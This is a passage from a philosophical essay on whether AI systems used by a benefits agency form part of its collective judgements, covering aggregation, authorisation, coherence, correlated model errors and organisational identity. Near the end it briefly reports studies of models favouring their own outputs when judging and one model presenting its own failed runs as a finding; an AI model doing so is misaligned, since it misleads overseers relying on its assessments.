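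List compares the part people play in group agents with their part in free-standing AI systems. People constitute a group agent, but they typically only cause an AI system to behave as it does, by designing it and putting it into operation, much as parents help to make an adult child who he or she is. The distinction also applies within the benefits agency when it uses such a system. The officials' judgements still constitute the agency's view that the amount is material, while the people who trained or bought the model are only among the causes of the agency's view that the income was undeclared. Velasquez, who traced every corporate action back to members' intentions, would have to say that nobody holds this second view and that the agency merely behaves as if it did.

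### Combining judgements and adding to them

An AI system can also simply combine people's judgements. Suppose the officials enter their own views on *p* and *q*, and the system applies the premise-based procedure. Replacing the case file doesn't change the result if the officials' entries stay the same. The agency's attitudes still supervene on its members' judgements, though only relative to the rule, as List says of summaries of group opinion.

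To test whether a system is an aggregator, which only combines human judgements, or a source, which adds its own, we can hold the human inputs fixed, vary all its other inputs, and check whether the output changes.

A language model that drafts the agency's decision may combine the officials' opinions and add a judgement in the same sentence. Suppose official A writes that the claimant hid her earnings, B that she reported them late, and C that the records are unclear. The model receives these opinions with the file, and its draft states that she "failed to report earnings of which she was aware". No official wrote that she was aware of them, and readers can't tell from the sentence where the claim came from. If the model inferred it from A's word "hid", it was combining opinions, or rather adopting A's. If it drew on a payslip in the file, or on how such decisions usually read in its training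 data, it was adding a judgement.

Even without the file, the model could still add material from its training, so someone would also have to check that an opinion supports each claim in the draft. Shuffling the opinions would also be useful. If the finding changes when C's page comes first, the model is using page order to reach it, a rule that nobody at the agency adopted.

Once the agency acts on such a draft, a mistaken summary of its officials' views becomes the agency's own judgement. List separates aggregate attitudes, which summarise what individuals think, from corporate attitudes, which a group holds as an agent and which guide its actions. If a model wrongly reports that most officials found undeclared income, a recount of their judgements will expose the error. But if the agency adopts the draft and sends the letter, it now judges that the income was undeclared. A recount would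 then show only that the agency disagrees with its officials, which sometimes happens anyway in groups that use a premise-based procedure.

### Tool or structure

We can call a system that settles *p* the agency's tool, like a calculator, but this only identifies who uses it and leaves open what the agency's judgement on *p* consists in. List allows that some of the weaker AI systems may be best viewed as advanced tools. That description fits when an official opens the wage records, looks at what the system has marked and makes up her own mind, because the judgement is hers. In the case-file test, however, no official makes a judgement about *p* for the system to assist.

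Schmitz and Bryson raise a different doubt, about whether general-purpose models are tools. Following Heidegger, they take tools to be things with a set purpose, which get their meaning when people apply them to problems. General-purpose models fit this description badly, especially those that call on other digital services without a person in between. They also deny that AI systems are moral agents, and propose that AI in a bureaucracy is part of the institution's structure, its "muscles, sinews, and ligaments", as hierarchy, procedure and record-keeping are. None of these bears responsibility, but they shape what officials can do. An official may cite an AI output to justify an action much as she would cite a rule or a precedent.

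This is a good description of a system that routes files, counts votes or posts letters, but it fits a system that settles *p* less well. Somebody must still apply the handbook's definition of income to this claimant, whereas the system's entry is already about her. Reading wage records is also more like seeing than like moving a limb. Schmitz and Bryson could answer that they exclude AI only from the organisation's orientation, meaning its goals and its choices between contested policies, and that whether someone had undeclared income is a question of fact. It often is, but whether income is "undeclared" may depend on whether a late report counts, and a system that settles this the same way in thousands of files has in effect made a policy.

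Treating the AI system as part of the organisation's structure also creates a problem for List and Pettit. They could treat structure as harmless to their account because it showed up in how the organisation's members were disposed to act. A trained model's parameters are not dispositions of any official, so this reasoning does not cover them.

### An extension of the organisation's mind

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a person's mind can include things outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, whereas other people would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, then he believed the museum was at that address even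 before he looked it up.

Brouwer and colleagues use airport security to illustrate two ways of applying this to an organisation. A metal detector might extend the mind of the guard who operates it, or it might extend the mind of airport security as a whole, alongside the guards. On the first view, a device can contribute only through a person, which seems wrong for a camera whose software recognises a danger and raises the alarm. Brouwer and colleagues also find it somewhat chauvinistic to treat a component as an extension of the nearest human when nobody would describe a person in the same job that way.

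They prefer to say that devices extend the mind of the whole collective, so that its attitudes supervene on people and devices together. In their example, Starbucks believes that now is a good time to expand into Namibia because the head of a regional division believes it. The company then adopts planning software and a policy of doing whatever the software recommends, and the software also recommends expanding. Starbucks still has the belief, but now has it "in virtue of the software's say-so".

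On this view the case-file test is no longer puzzling. An entry in its system makes the agency believe that the income was undeclared, and what differs between the two files is part of the agency's mind but not of any official's. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has applied the same idea to corporate law. The comparison with Otto is imperfect, because he had accepted the address when he wrote it down, whereas nobody at the agency had accepted the entry before the system made it. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether belief requires past acceptance.

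If a mind can extend this far, it needs a boundary somewhere. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, proposes three criteria for people and machines to form a single collective agent:

- Goal alignment: the parts work towards a shared set of goals, and the AI's objectives reliably fit human values, even though the AI need not understand them.
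- Functional complementarity: people and AI contribute different abilities, and together do what neither could do alone.
- Stable interactivity: the connection between them lasts, adapts to how people vary and recovers from errors.

In the article's example, a radiologist looks for tumours with an AI system. The radiologist learns what the system's confidence levels mean and where it tends to go wrong, and the system improves with the radiologist's feedback. The Dutch childcare benefits model would probably fail this standard of interactivity, because the officials who received its cases could not see what had produced a score and so had little chance to learn where it went wrong.

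The main objection to such accounts is "cognitive bloat". If contributing to someone's thinking were enough to make something part of their mind, a scholar's mind would include the servers of Google and Wikipedia while the scholar was using them to write a paper, which is absurd. The philosopher Robert Rupert made a similar point about a phonebook, and added that memory and external records follow different causal laws. For example, old memories interfere with new ones, but a new line in a notebook doesn't affect the lines above it.

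*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* replies that Rupert's contrast loses its force for AI systems that change with use. It also argues that a component extends a mind only if its contribution is constitutive, meaning that the component is inseparable from the system's computational architecture and indispensable to how the system processes information. Other contributions, such as a calculator's, are instrumental. For full integration, the article also requires continuous feedback in both directions.

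The distinction is needed, but these conditions draw it in the wrong place. The benefits agency could go back to reading wage records by hand next month, so the system is not indispensable, but today it settles *p* in every case. The feedback condition would exclude a model that the agency always follows and never corrects, even though the officials' own views matter least in that case. Functionalism suggests a simpler test, which is whether the organisation acts on the output as its answer to the question without anyone judging the question again. The scholar reads what Google returns and then decides what to write, so the search results are not yet her beliefs. The agency raises a debt when the system outputs "yes", without an official judging the question again. An official who glances at each entry and approves nearly all of them is a borderline case, and there the deference rate helps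 to show whether the official is judging the cases.

### Membership

The boldest answer is that the system joins the officials as a member. A workshop at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, listed as an open question whether AI systems could be members of group agents. A member, unlike a mere part, has to contribute as an agent. Brouwer and colleagues note that a motion sensor gives information to airport security but, on most views, is not an agent.

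An AI system may not need much to count as an agent. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies List and Pettit's conditions for agency to a large language model. Its weights and activations could count as representational states, its prompt and fine-tuning as motivational states, and its output text as action. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends a stronger claim, that an AI system can have free will if the best explanation of what it does treats it as an intentional agent that chooses between alternatives and controls its actions. A model that only enters "yes" or "no" hardly needs such an explanation, because the design stance is enough, but a system that notices a missing payslip, writes to the employer and reconsiders when the answer arrives has a better claim to agency.

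Dai does not conclude from AI's agency that it has ethical standing, and argues that for ethical questions we should see AI as the outcome of political processes, in which people with conflicting aims decide what to build. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes AI agents from staff. Groups of AI agents divide up work, follow routines and coordinate, but their behaviour depends on things like context, protocol and memory, where human colleagues have motivation, identity, trust and moral agency. Whether this rules out membership depends on why we want to know who the members are. We can treat a capable system in an official's post much like the official if we want to trace where the agency's judgements come from, but it is not a colleague in the same sense if we want to know who might object to an instruction or refuse to carry it out.

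Making the system a member would save List and Pettit's thesis, since a change in the file would then change a member's judgement. Brouwer and colleagues consider the same move for the parliamentarian with the gavel. But if anyone whose conduct helps to fix the group's attitudes counted as a member, organisations could not decide for themselves who belongs to them, as they plainly do. The move would also remove much of the thesis's appeal, because the thesis implied that anything the agency believes can be explained by the thinking of people one could ask. For the simple system in the case-file test, the extension answer seems the best of the four, because it explains the flipped judgement without crediting a yes-or-no classifier with agency.

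### Authorising a judgement that nobody knows

Those who think an organisation's attitudes rest on its members' judgements can point to the people who adopted the AI system. Managers approved it and officials agreed to go by its entries, so perhaps they hold whatever judgements it enters, as a client is bound by what a lawyer signs. Hobbes similarly held that a group becomes an agent when it authorises someone to speak and act for the whole. Pettit objects that such a group agent is redundant, because everything about it can be described by talking about individuals. But if the authorised spokesperson is an AI system, there may be no individual whose view one could report instead.

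Being bound by a judgement is different from holding it. Suppose the managers have tested the system and believe that 95% of its entries are correct, so they expect about 50 of every 1,000 to be wrong. If authorising the system meant believing each entry, they would believe all 1,000 and also believe that about 50 of them are false. Instead, they believe that the system is accurate enough for the agency to act on. This explains why the entry counts as the agency's judgement, but not why the agency judged one way rather than the other, because the managers believe it whichever version of the file the claimant has.

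How much an authorisation covers depends on what the person who gave it could have worked out. If a manager approves a written rule that monthly wages over £100 count as undeclared when they are missing from the claim, that manager has more or less accepted the result in every file, because anyone with the rule and the file can derive it. A manager who approves a learned model has seen an error rate and perhaps some sample cases. That approval covers using the model on this question, for files like those in the test, with roughly that many mistakes, but it does not amount to a view about any particular claimant. If the agency starts receiving claims from people who earn money through delivery apps, whose records look quite different, the approval may not even cover using the model on them, although its results will look as certain on the screen as before.

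List includes authorising among the roles that can make people responsible for what a group agent or an AI system does. The managers can be responsible in this way even if none of them ever shared the judgement.

### When the supplier changes the model

The managers also approved the model on the assumption that it would not change after they tested it. Many organisations do not control whether their model changes. Schmitz and Bryson describe a market in which a few providers with global reach train general-purpose models centrally, and clients commonly use them through an interface that hides how they work. Training such a model from scratch takes months, but the provider can change its behaviour very quickly with further training.

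Suppose forty benefits agencies use one supplier's model to settle *p*, and the supplier updates it. The officials' beliefs, the rules and the files stay the same, but the new version gives a different answer for 60 files in every 1,000. Of these, 30 change from "yes" to "no" and 30 from "no" to "yes", so each agency records as many "yes" entries as before and a manager who watches the totals will notice nothing. If each agency handles 1,000 files a week, 2,400 claimants a week get a different finding from the one the old version would have given. Someone would have to run the same files through both versions to detect the change.

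A law firm that speaks for a company is a milder case of outside judgement, because it takes up a particular matter for a particular client and a lawyer can explain the stance. The model's supplier, by contrast, has changed the judgements of forty organisations, perhaps to improve the model at something unrelated to benefits. Forty separate panels would have made different mistakes from one another, and an official on one of them might have questioned a strange reading of the rules. Schmitz and Bryson value this plurality among officials and fear that AI will reduce it. They add that AI systems may be biased towards their providers' interests, and that a provider may lose interest in a product on which a government depends.

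A client agency could reply that by signing a contract that allows updates, it authorised whatever the current version enters. That authorisation is weaker than the managers' original one, because it covers versions that did not exist when they signed and that nobody at the agency has tested. The supplier doesn't provide the missing judgement either, because nobody there has heard of this claimant or has a view about whether she declared her wages.

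## Whether AI makes an organisation's judgements more or less coherent

A finding that no official holds can still fit the agency's other findings. It may even fit them better than the officials' own votes would. Officials A, B and C were each consistent, but together they accepted *p* and *q* and rejected *d*. A single AI system answering all three questions might have prevented that contradiction. This depends on how the agency divides the questions between the system and its staff, and on how consistent the system is.

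Besides coherence, people want an organisation's judgements to be accurate, meaning true, and responsive, meaning that they follow what the members think. Suppose the claimant's employer did take the wages back, so that she had nothing to declare. If the agency records that she had undeclared income, that the amount was material and that she owes a debt, its judgements are coherent, but she gets a demand for £2,300 that she doesn't owe.

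### Three ways to divide the questions

List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet four requirements at once: handle every combination of views, count all judges equally, decide each question by the same rule using only the judges' views on that question, and always produce complete and consistent judgements. An AI system doesn't remove this limit, but it changes which requirement the agency gives up.

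The agency could have one system answer every question. If the system is consistent, so is the agency, whatever the officials think. But the judges no longer have equal weight, because the system's answers count and the officials' don't. Even if the system isn't a judge, and the officials are still equal because none of them counts, the agency no longer treats questions alike. If the officials vote the same way on *p* as on *q*, and the system enters "yes" for *p* and "no" for *q*, the same votes produce different results. Moen argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that a group under a dictator isn't an agent, since its attitudes are simply the dictator's. If this also holds for AI systems, the agency becomes more coherent but loses its claim to have views of its own.

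Alternatively, a language model could read the officials' opinions and draft a consistent decision. The organisation would then no longer decide each question separately by the same method. Each of *p*, *q* and not-*d* has two supporters, but a consistent draft can accept only two of the three.

| Draft | Majority it overrules | Officials' answers it contradicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, *q*, *d* | against the debt | 4 of 9 | debt |
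| *p*, not-*q*, not-*d* | for *q* | 4 of 9 | no debt |
| not-*p*, *q*, not-*d* | for *p* | 4 of 9 | no debt |

The three drafts are equally faithful to the officials, so the model has to choose between them on some other ground. The model would do better to point out the conflict without resolving it. Pettit favours something similar for groups of people. As Moen describes it, members see how the group has voted, then discuss and change their votes until the group's judgements fit together.

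An organisation's judgements are most likely to become incoherent when the AI system decides the premises and officials keep the final decision, even though this sounds like a sensible compromise.

| | *p*: income was undeclared | *q*: the amount is material | *d*: raise a debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | yes | yes | |
| Official A | | | yes |
| Official B | | | no |
| Official C | | | no |
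| Agency | yes | yes | no |

The agency now holds *p*, *q* and not-*d*, along with the rule that *p* and *q* suffice for *d*. With people alone, this contradiction required a panel in which different majorities accepted *p* and *q*, but with the system, one official is enough. Suppose the official reads each file, has an independent 90% chance of agreeing with the system on each premise, and decides on the debt accordingly. When the system enters "yes" for both premises, the official agrees with both in 81% of files and rejects the debt in the other 19%. Every 1,000 such files therefore contain 190 contradictions, though neither the official nor the system has been inconsistent. An official who always deferred to the system would produce none, so a high deference rate can make an agency look more coherent.

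This arrangement drops two of the theorem's conditions, because the system outweighs the officials on *p* and *q*, and the agency settles *d* in a different way from *p* and *q*. Dropping a condition makes coherence possible but doesn't guarantee it, and here the agency's judgements still contradict each other.

Porello's *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* (2017) shows that majority voting can stay consistent in a logic weaker than classical logic. That logic distinguishes a "*p* and *q*" whose halves may have different supporters from a "*p* and *q*" that the same people support as a whole. An agency could apply this idea by recording who accepted each entry. The record would then show that the system accepts the premises and the officials reject the debt, which is not a contradiction. But the agency still has to decide whether to send the letter, and a fraud team that opens the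 file next year may see only "undeclared income: yes", without seeing who accepted it.

Removing the contradiction can also make things worse. If the system missed the employer's letter and the officials found it, the agency's record is incoherent but the claimant gets the right result. A manager who removed the contradiction by having software derive *d* from the system's premises would send her the wrong demand. A contradiction is evidence of a mistake, so the agency should find the mistake before it changes the record. One easy way to do this is to require any official who rejects a debt to name the premise they dispute.

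### How consistent the models are

An agency that lets one model answer everything is only as coherent as the model. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, tested models' coherence on a medical task structured much like the debt decision. Reviewers who assess a clinical trial for bias answer 22 specific questions. Published rules turn the answers into a rating for each of five areas, and the worst of these ratings generally becomes the overall one. For 626 assessments, Huang and colleagues asked ten models for both the answers and the ratings, then compared each model's ratings with those the rules derive from its own answers.

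Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with area ratings that matched its own answers 87.61% of the time, but it followed the rules throughout an assessment only 45.13% of the time. Four of the six open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, did so less than 2% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this an error compounding effect, though for Gemini most of the drop comes from one area, where the match rate was 58%. In the other four areas it was about 88% or higher, and multiplying the five rates gives 47%, close to the observed rate. All ten models were good at the last step, taking the worst rating.

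Enforcing the rules raised accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model. So an agency that uses a model to judge both premises should use ordinary software, not the model, for the conclusion, because one line of code can derive *d* from *p* and *q* without logical errors.

The wording of a question matters too. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four variants of each. If the original asks whether the ground is wet, one variant asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. The others restate a condition backwards, reverse the expected answer or change only the grammar.

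| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

If GPT-5.4-mini had a 1.1% chance of error on each version, independently, it would have got all five right about 95% of the time, so the rewording itself must cause most of its failures. Raising the model's reasoning effort increased its score to 85.4%. The same setting left GPT-5.4's score unchanged, because a sharp drop on questions about "all" and "some" cancelled out its gains on other questions. It wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 "all" and "some" questions.

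These scores mix coherence with accuracy, since a model that gave the same wrong answer to all five versions would be consistent but still fail. The questions come from templates, and Gu and Chen ran them in April 2026, so newer models may do better. Still, their results show that a model's accuracy on one wording poorly predicts how it will handle another.

A model can give different answers even when the wording is identical. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two small OpenAI models changed their verdicts when they repeated the same evaluation. At an ordinary setting for randomness, the rates were 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. With randomness set to zero, they fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, though GPT-4.1-mini's rate on one question was still 50%. The remaining variation probably comes from how the supplier's computers process requests. Both models are old by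 now, but the problem for agencies is more general. An agency normally asks once and files the answer, so nobody finds out whether a second run would have gone the other way.

### Over time and between departments

A person can change her mind without contradicting herself, as long as she gives up the old belief. This is harder for an organisation, because its old judgements stay in force until somebody withdraws them. Suppose the agency's system used to record wages reported a week late as "undeclared", but after a model update it records them as "declared" from June. The agency keeps deducting £50 a month from people who reported late in May, but deducts nothing from those who reported late in June. It is now applying two incompatible readings of the same rule, and will do so until someone reopens the May files.

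Past decisions also bear on new ones, as they did for the party that voted on taxes and defence. A court can look up its earlier reasoning, but Pettit observes that many groups agree on a result without agreeing on the reasons for it. An agency with a learned model may have thousands of past findings and no reasons for them, so its staff can't easily tell what those findings commit it to. The model doesn't look up those findings either, unless someone has built it to.

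Prompts, the written instructions that a language model receives with each file, can lead an agency to record contradictory judgements about the same claimant on the same day. For example, the debt team might use its prompt to ask whether there is evidence that the claimant declared her wages, while the fraud team asks whether there is evidence that she concealed them. If the file contains no evidence either way, the model correctly answers "no" to both. The debt team's software then records undeclared income, and the fraud team's software records that all is in order. The model's answers are consistent, but the records conflict because two programmers each treated a lack of evidence that something happened as proof that it did not.

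Departments may also buy different models. If two models are each right about *p* in 95% of files and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 9.5% of files (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If both departments assess the same 20,000 claimants in a year, the agency would hold contradictory views on 1,900 of them.

What an organisation says can also conflict with what its systems do. The Dutch tax administration, for instance, denied using nationality to select childcare benefit applicants while its risk model was doing so. If an organisation's attitudes are those its spokespeople avow, the tax administration held that nationality was irrelevant, but if they are those that guide its actions, it treated nationality as a sign of risk. A functionalist will lean towards the second view, but other parts of an organisation may act on the avowed policy, by training staff or answering complaints in line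 with it. In that case both attitudes guide what the organisation does, and it really is divided.

### How much agreement is worth

An agency could remove most contradictions between its departments by using the same model and prompt everywhere, but agreement between departments would then be weaker evidence that their judgements were correct.

If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. If all three copy one model that is right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 70%. Copying reduces the reliability of unanimous judgements even more. When three independent reviewers agree, they are right about 93% of the time, because all three are wrong in only 2.7% of cases. Reviewers who copy the same model always agree, but they are right only 70%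 of the time.

Different models vary in their answers, but their errors are far from independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct models were sometimes outvoted.

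Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent judgement a panel of AI models loses when their errors are correlated. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they are equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right on about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

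Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. However, the nine models were equivalent to only 1.99 independent judges on another test with fixed right answers. People also make the same mistakes as each other. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. Three officials who trained together and use one handbook are probably less independent than ten strangers, which narrows the gap between people and models by an unknown amount.

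The pattern also appears in forecasting. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

Getting a second opinion from a different company's AI model may do little to stop both models from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models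 accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% against 9.8%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, it was slightly higher, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

A simple calculation shows why diversity among models helps so little. If two models each wrongly accept a share *e* of false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, both will accept *e*² + *re*(1 − *e*) of those claims. Suppose two systems each wrongly find undeclared income for 10% of the people who declared everything. If their errors were independent, both systems would wrongly flag 10 of every 1,000 honest claimants. With a correlation of 0.36 they would both flag about 42, and with 0.26 about 33. Halving each system's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the number to about 20.

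Voting is also limited, as Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, because a vote cannot be right on a question that every voter gets wrong. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models Chen tested failed on the same 17, or 5.2%, about two and a half times what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. (An error in the answer key would look the same, so the true figure could be lower.) Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats the best single one on tasks with checkable answers, unless something in the question shows which model to trust. Any gains come from models that fail on different questions.

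Agreement means least when a model reviews its own work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so someone still has to find the flaws in their work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra badly misread its own mistake. It ran an experiment on other models with an output limit so tight that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models.

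Models may also favour their own work when they compare it with someone else's. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this self-preference and could increase it. In a hiring experiment whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written themselves, even when content quality was held equal. Holding quality equal matters because a model's preference for its own writing may partly reflect real differences in quality, as *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes. If the benefits agency uses one model both to draft its findings and to assess appeals against them, a claimant's own letter competes with text that the model wrote. If the appeals stage then upholds nearly every first decision,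 those decisions will look sound, even if the result partly reflects the model's self-preference.

### Finding contradictions

AI could also make organisations more coherent than they have ever been, by finding contradictions between their files. One official may accept an employer's letter as genuine while a colleague working on another file rejects the same letter as a forgery. A claimant may be recorded as living alone in her housing file but as having a partner who looks after the children in her childcare file. No official would notice either contradiction, because none reads both files. An agency with 10,000 findings has about 50 million pairs to compare, which is too many for people but feasible for software. Even so, a system that wrongly flagged one pair in 100,000 would raise about 500 false alarms.

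Comparing findings in pairs misses some contradictions, though. In the officials' panel, any two of *p*, *q* and not-*d* are compatible, and the contradiction shows up only when all three are checked together with the rule. Ten thousand findings make about 167 billion triples, so it is more practical to sort the findings by claimant and write the agency's rules down formally. An ordinary program can then check each file. The AI system turns letters and case notes into entries like *p* and *q*, and its mistakes will lead the program to report some contradictions that aren't in the original documents.

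Methods for the next step exist, but developers have aimed them more at models' answers than at organisations' records. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes one that takes a set of related answers, weights the logical constraints between them, and uses a solver to find the answers that satisfy as many constraints as possible. This is useful for locating a conflict, but an agency should be wary of letting the solver repair it. Changing any one of *p*, *q* and not-*d* can make the three consistent, so the choice depends on the weights, and whoever sets them decides whether the claimant pays. If the system flags the conflict and the officials reopen the file, the agency becomes more coherent and its judgements still respond to its members.

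Such a system cannot find an error that is consistent with everything else. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventty-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a checker can detect this without knowing any arithmetic. Such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, at least one of the models had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the checker cannot distinguish from a correct answer. A model trained to avoid contradicting itself makes nearly all its errors this way. If every department's system has overlooked the employer's letter, the agency's records about the claimant will agree with one another, and the agency will discover the mistake only if someone rings the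 employer.

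## When a changed organisation counts as a different agent

Suppose that, a few years after the benefits agency brought in an AI system, a model produces the agency's findings and hardly any official has a view about a particular claimant. An official who has worked there throughout might say that it is a different agency now. That could be true if the official means qualitatively different, and false if they mean numerically different. Two copies of a repayment letter are qualitatively the same because they are exactly alike, but they are still two letters. The claimant is numerically the same at twenty and at sixty because she is one person, though almost everything about her may have changed.

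The official could be making any of four claims:

| Claim | What would show it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent has new attitudes | It answers the same question differently | After a court ruling, officials stop treating late reports as undeclared income |
| The same agent forms its attitudes in a new way | Its answers depend on different things, even if they come out the same | A model settles whether income was undeclared, and no official considers it |
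| A new agent has taken the old one's place | Whatever keeps a group agent the same over time has broken off | Parliament abolishes the agency and sets up another with the same staff |
| No agent is left | Ascribing beliefs and goals to the organisation no longer helps to explain what it does | Staff carry out whatever a minister's office dictates, case by case |

The agency could test the model on last year's files. If the model reached the officials' finding in every case, the agency's attitudes would be the same as before, but it would still form them in a new way. No such test can show that a new agent has replaced the old one, because a successor might behave exactly as its predecessor did, and the same agency might behave quite differently after a reform. Any claim of replacement needs an account of what keeps a group agent the same over time.

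As for the claim that no agent is left, Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, points out that we don't need to posit a mind for a puppet if a puppeteer explains its movements. The same goes for a group that a charismatic leader controls. But an AI supplier is seldom a puppeteer in this sense, because it has no view about individual claimants. As long as the agency's own records and goals explain why it deducts £50 a month and no more, there is still a reason to treat it as an agent. (Eliminativists such as Moen would say that there was never a group agent to lose.)

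### Replacing the officials one at a time

Suppose the agency has 300 officials in 100 panels of three. Every week it gives one official's vote to a model. The model takes one seat on every panel, then a second, then the third. After 300 weeks, almost six years, one official remains, who signs each day's decisions without reading them. Is this still the same agency as in week 1?

One view is that a group lasts only as long as it has the same members. On this view, the agency ended when the first official left, and would have ended even if another person had filled the post. Jansen (2007), in *The Diachronic Identity of Social Entities*, notes that the Italian national football team won the World Cup in 1934 and again in 2006 with entirely different players. The view also fails when the members stay but their role changes. If all 300 officials had stayed on to sign whatever the model decided,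 the agency would have had the same members, but they would no longer have decided anything.

Structuralists hold that a group persists only if its structure continues, meaning its positions and the relations between them, such as three seats and a majority rule. Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, defends a flexible version. On this version, some positions may require a particular occupant. The band Florence and the Machine has changed musicians, but would probably not be the same band without its singer, Florence Welch. The structure can also change, as long as whatever it rests on allows the change. If a committee's charter allows both majority voting and unanimity, the committee can switch between them and remain the same committee. If the charter forbids unanimity, Lasagni holds that a committee using that rule is numerically a different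 one.

On this account, the benefits agency survives if its founding statute lets software take over its officials' roles. If the statute requires officials to decide, the old agency ended when software replaced the first official, which is hard to accept. Lasagni says that a committee that broke its charter like this would probably face sanctions. But if the old committee no longer exists, it cannot be punished for the breach. It seems better to say that an organisation can break its own rules and still be the same organisation.

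Pettit's work suggests looking at whether the agency keeps its commitments. He argues that nobody can take a group seriously if its past judgements never dictate its present ones. By that standard, the agency in week 300 looks like the same agent if it keeps to the £50 agreement from week 1 and stands by its old findings until it has a reason to revise them. Software may do this more reliably than people, who forget agreements and leave. But a new agency that took over the old one's agreements would keep them too, so keeping commitments can't be enough to make it the same agent. Pettit also holds that a group agent cannot exist without members, so this one's existence would depend on the official who signs.

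The clearest answer comes from the law. Diamantis (2022), in *Corporate Identity*, infers from mainly American rules on criminal liability that a corporation stays the same through new owners, new managers and internal reform, and that only something like dissolution ends it. If the same approach applied to a public agency, the agency would have remained the same body throughout the six years. But this approach settles only whom a court can hold liable, not whether that body still has beliefs and goals. Fourie's distinction between legal personhood and agency allows for a legal person that cannot act for itself.

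A fifth answer starts from what a group is made of. Fine (2020), in *The Identity of Social Groups*, places groups in the same general category as material things and tries to explain how they can change members while remaining the same. Berrutti Bartesaghi, in *Constituted Group Agents*, argues that an agent has to be a material object, since action must start somewhere, and that members constitute a group without being parts of it. If an official were part of the agency, her arm would be part of it too. On this view, only one official is left to constitute the agency, unless servers can also help to constitute it. A functionalist has no reason to exclude servers, and Diamantis mentions that some corporations already have no human constituents.

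### Gradual change and change of kind

It is hard to name a plausible week in which the old agency ended. If it ended in week 151, replacing one judgement out of 300 created a new agent, although replacing a similar one the week before had not. Identity is also transitive, so if each week's agency is the same as the previous week's, the agency in week 300 is the same as the one in week 1. Someone who can't find a break should probably accept that there was one agency throughout, or say that in some weeks the question of whether it was still the old agency has no answer.

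The organisation could still have become a different kind of agent, because small changes add up. Its agency can be almost exactly the same from one week to the next and still end up very unlike what it was at the start. Children become adults in the same gradual way, and the law sets a particular birthday because it needs a definite cutoff.

The number of officials left is also a poor guide to how far the change has gone. Suppose each panel decides each question by majority vote, and the model votes the same way in every seat it fills on a panel. For the first 100 weeks, the two officials left on a panel can outvote the model whenever they agree. From week 101, one panel a week gets a second model vote, after which its remaining official can never change a result. By week 200, a third of the officials are still reading files and voting, but the last 100 replacements make no difference to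 what the agency decides.

Control of a panel's findings therefore passes from people to models when the panel gets its second model vote. The change is abrupt in each panel but takes 100 weeks across the agency. People's judgements could still settle every finding in week 100 but settled none in week 200, so the agency changed in kind, even if it survived.

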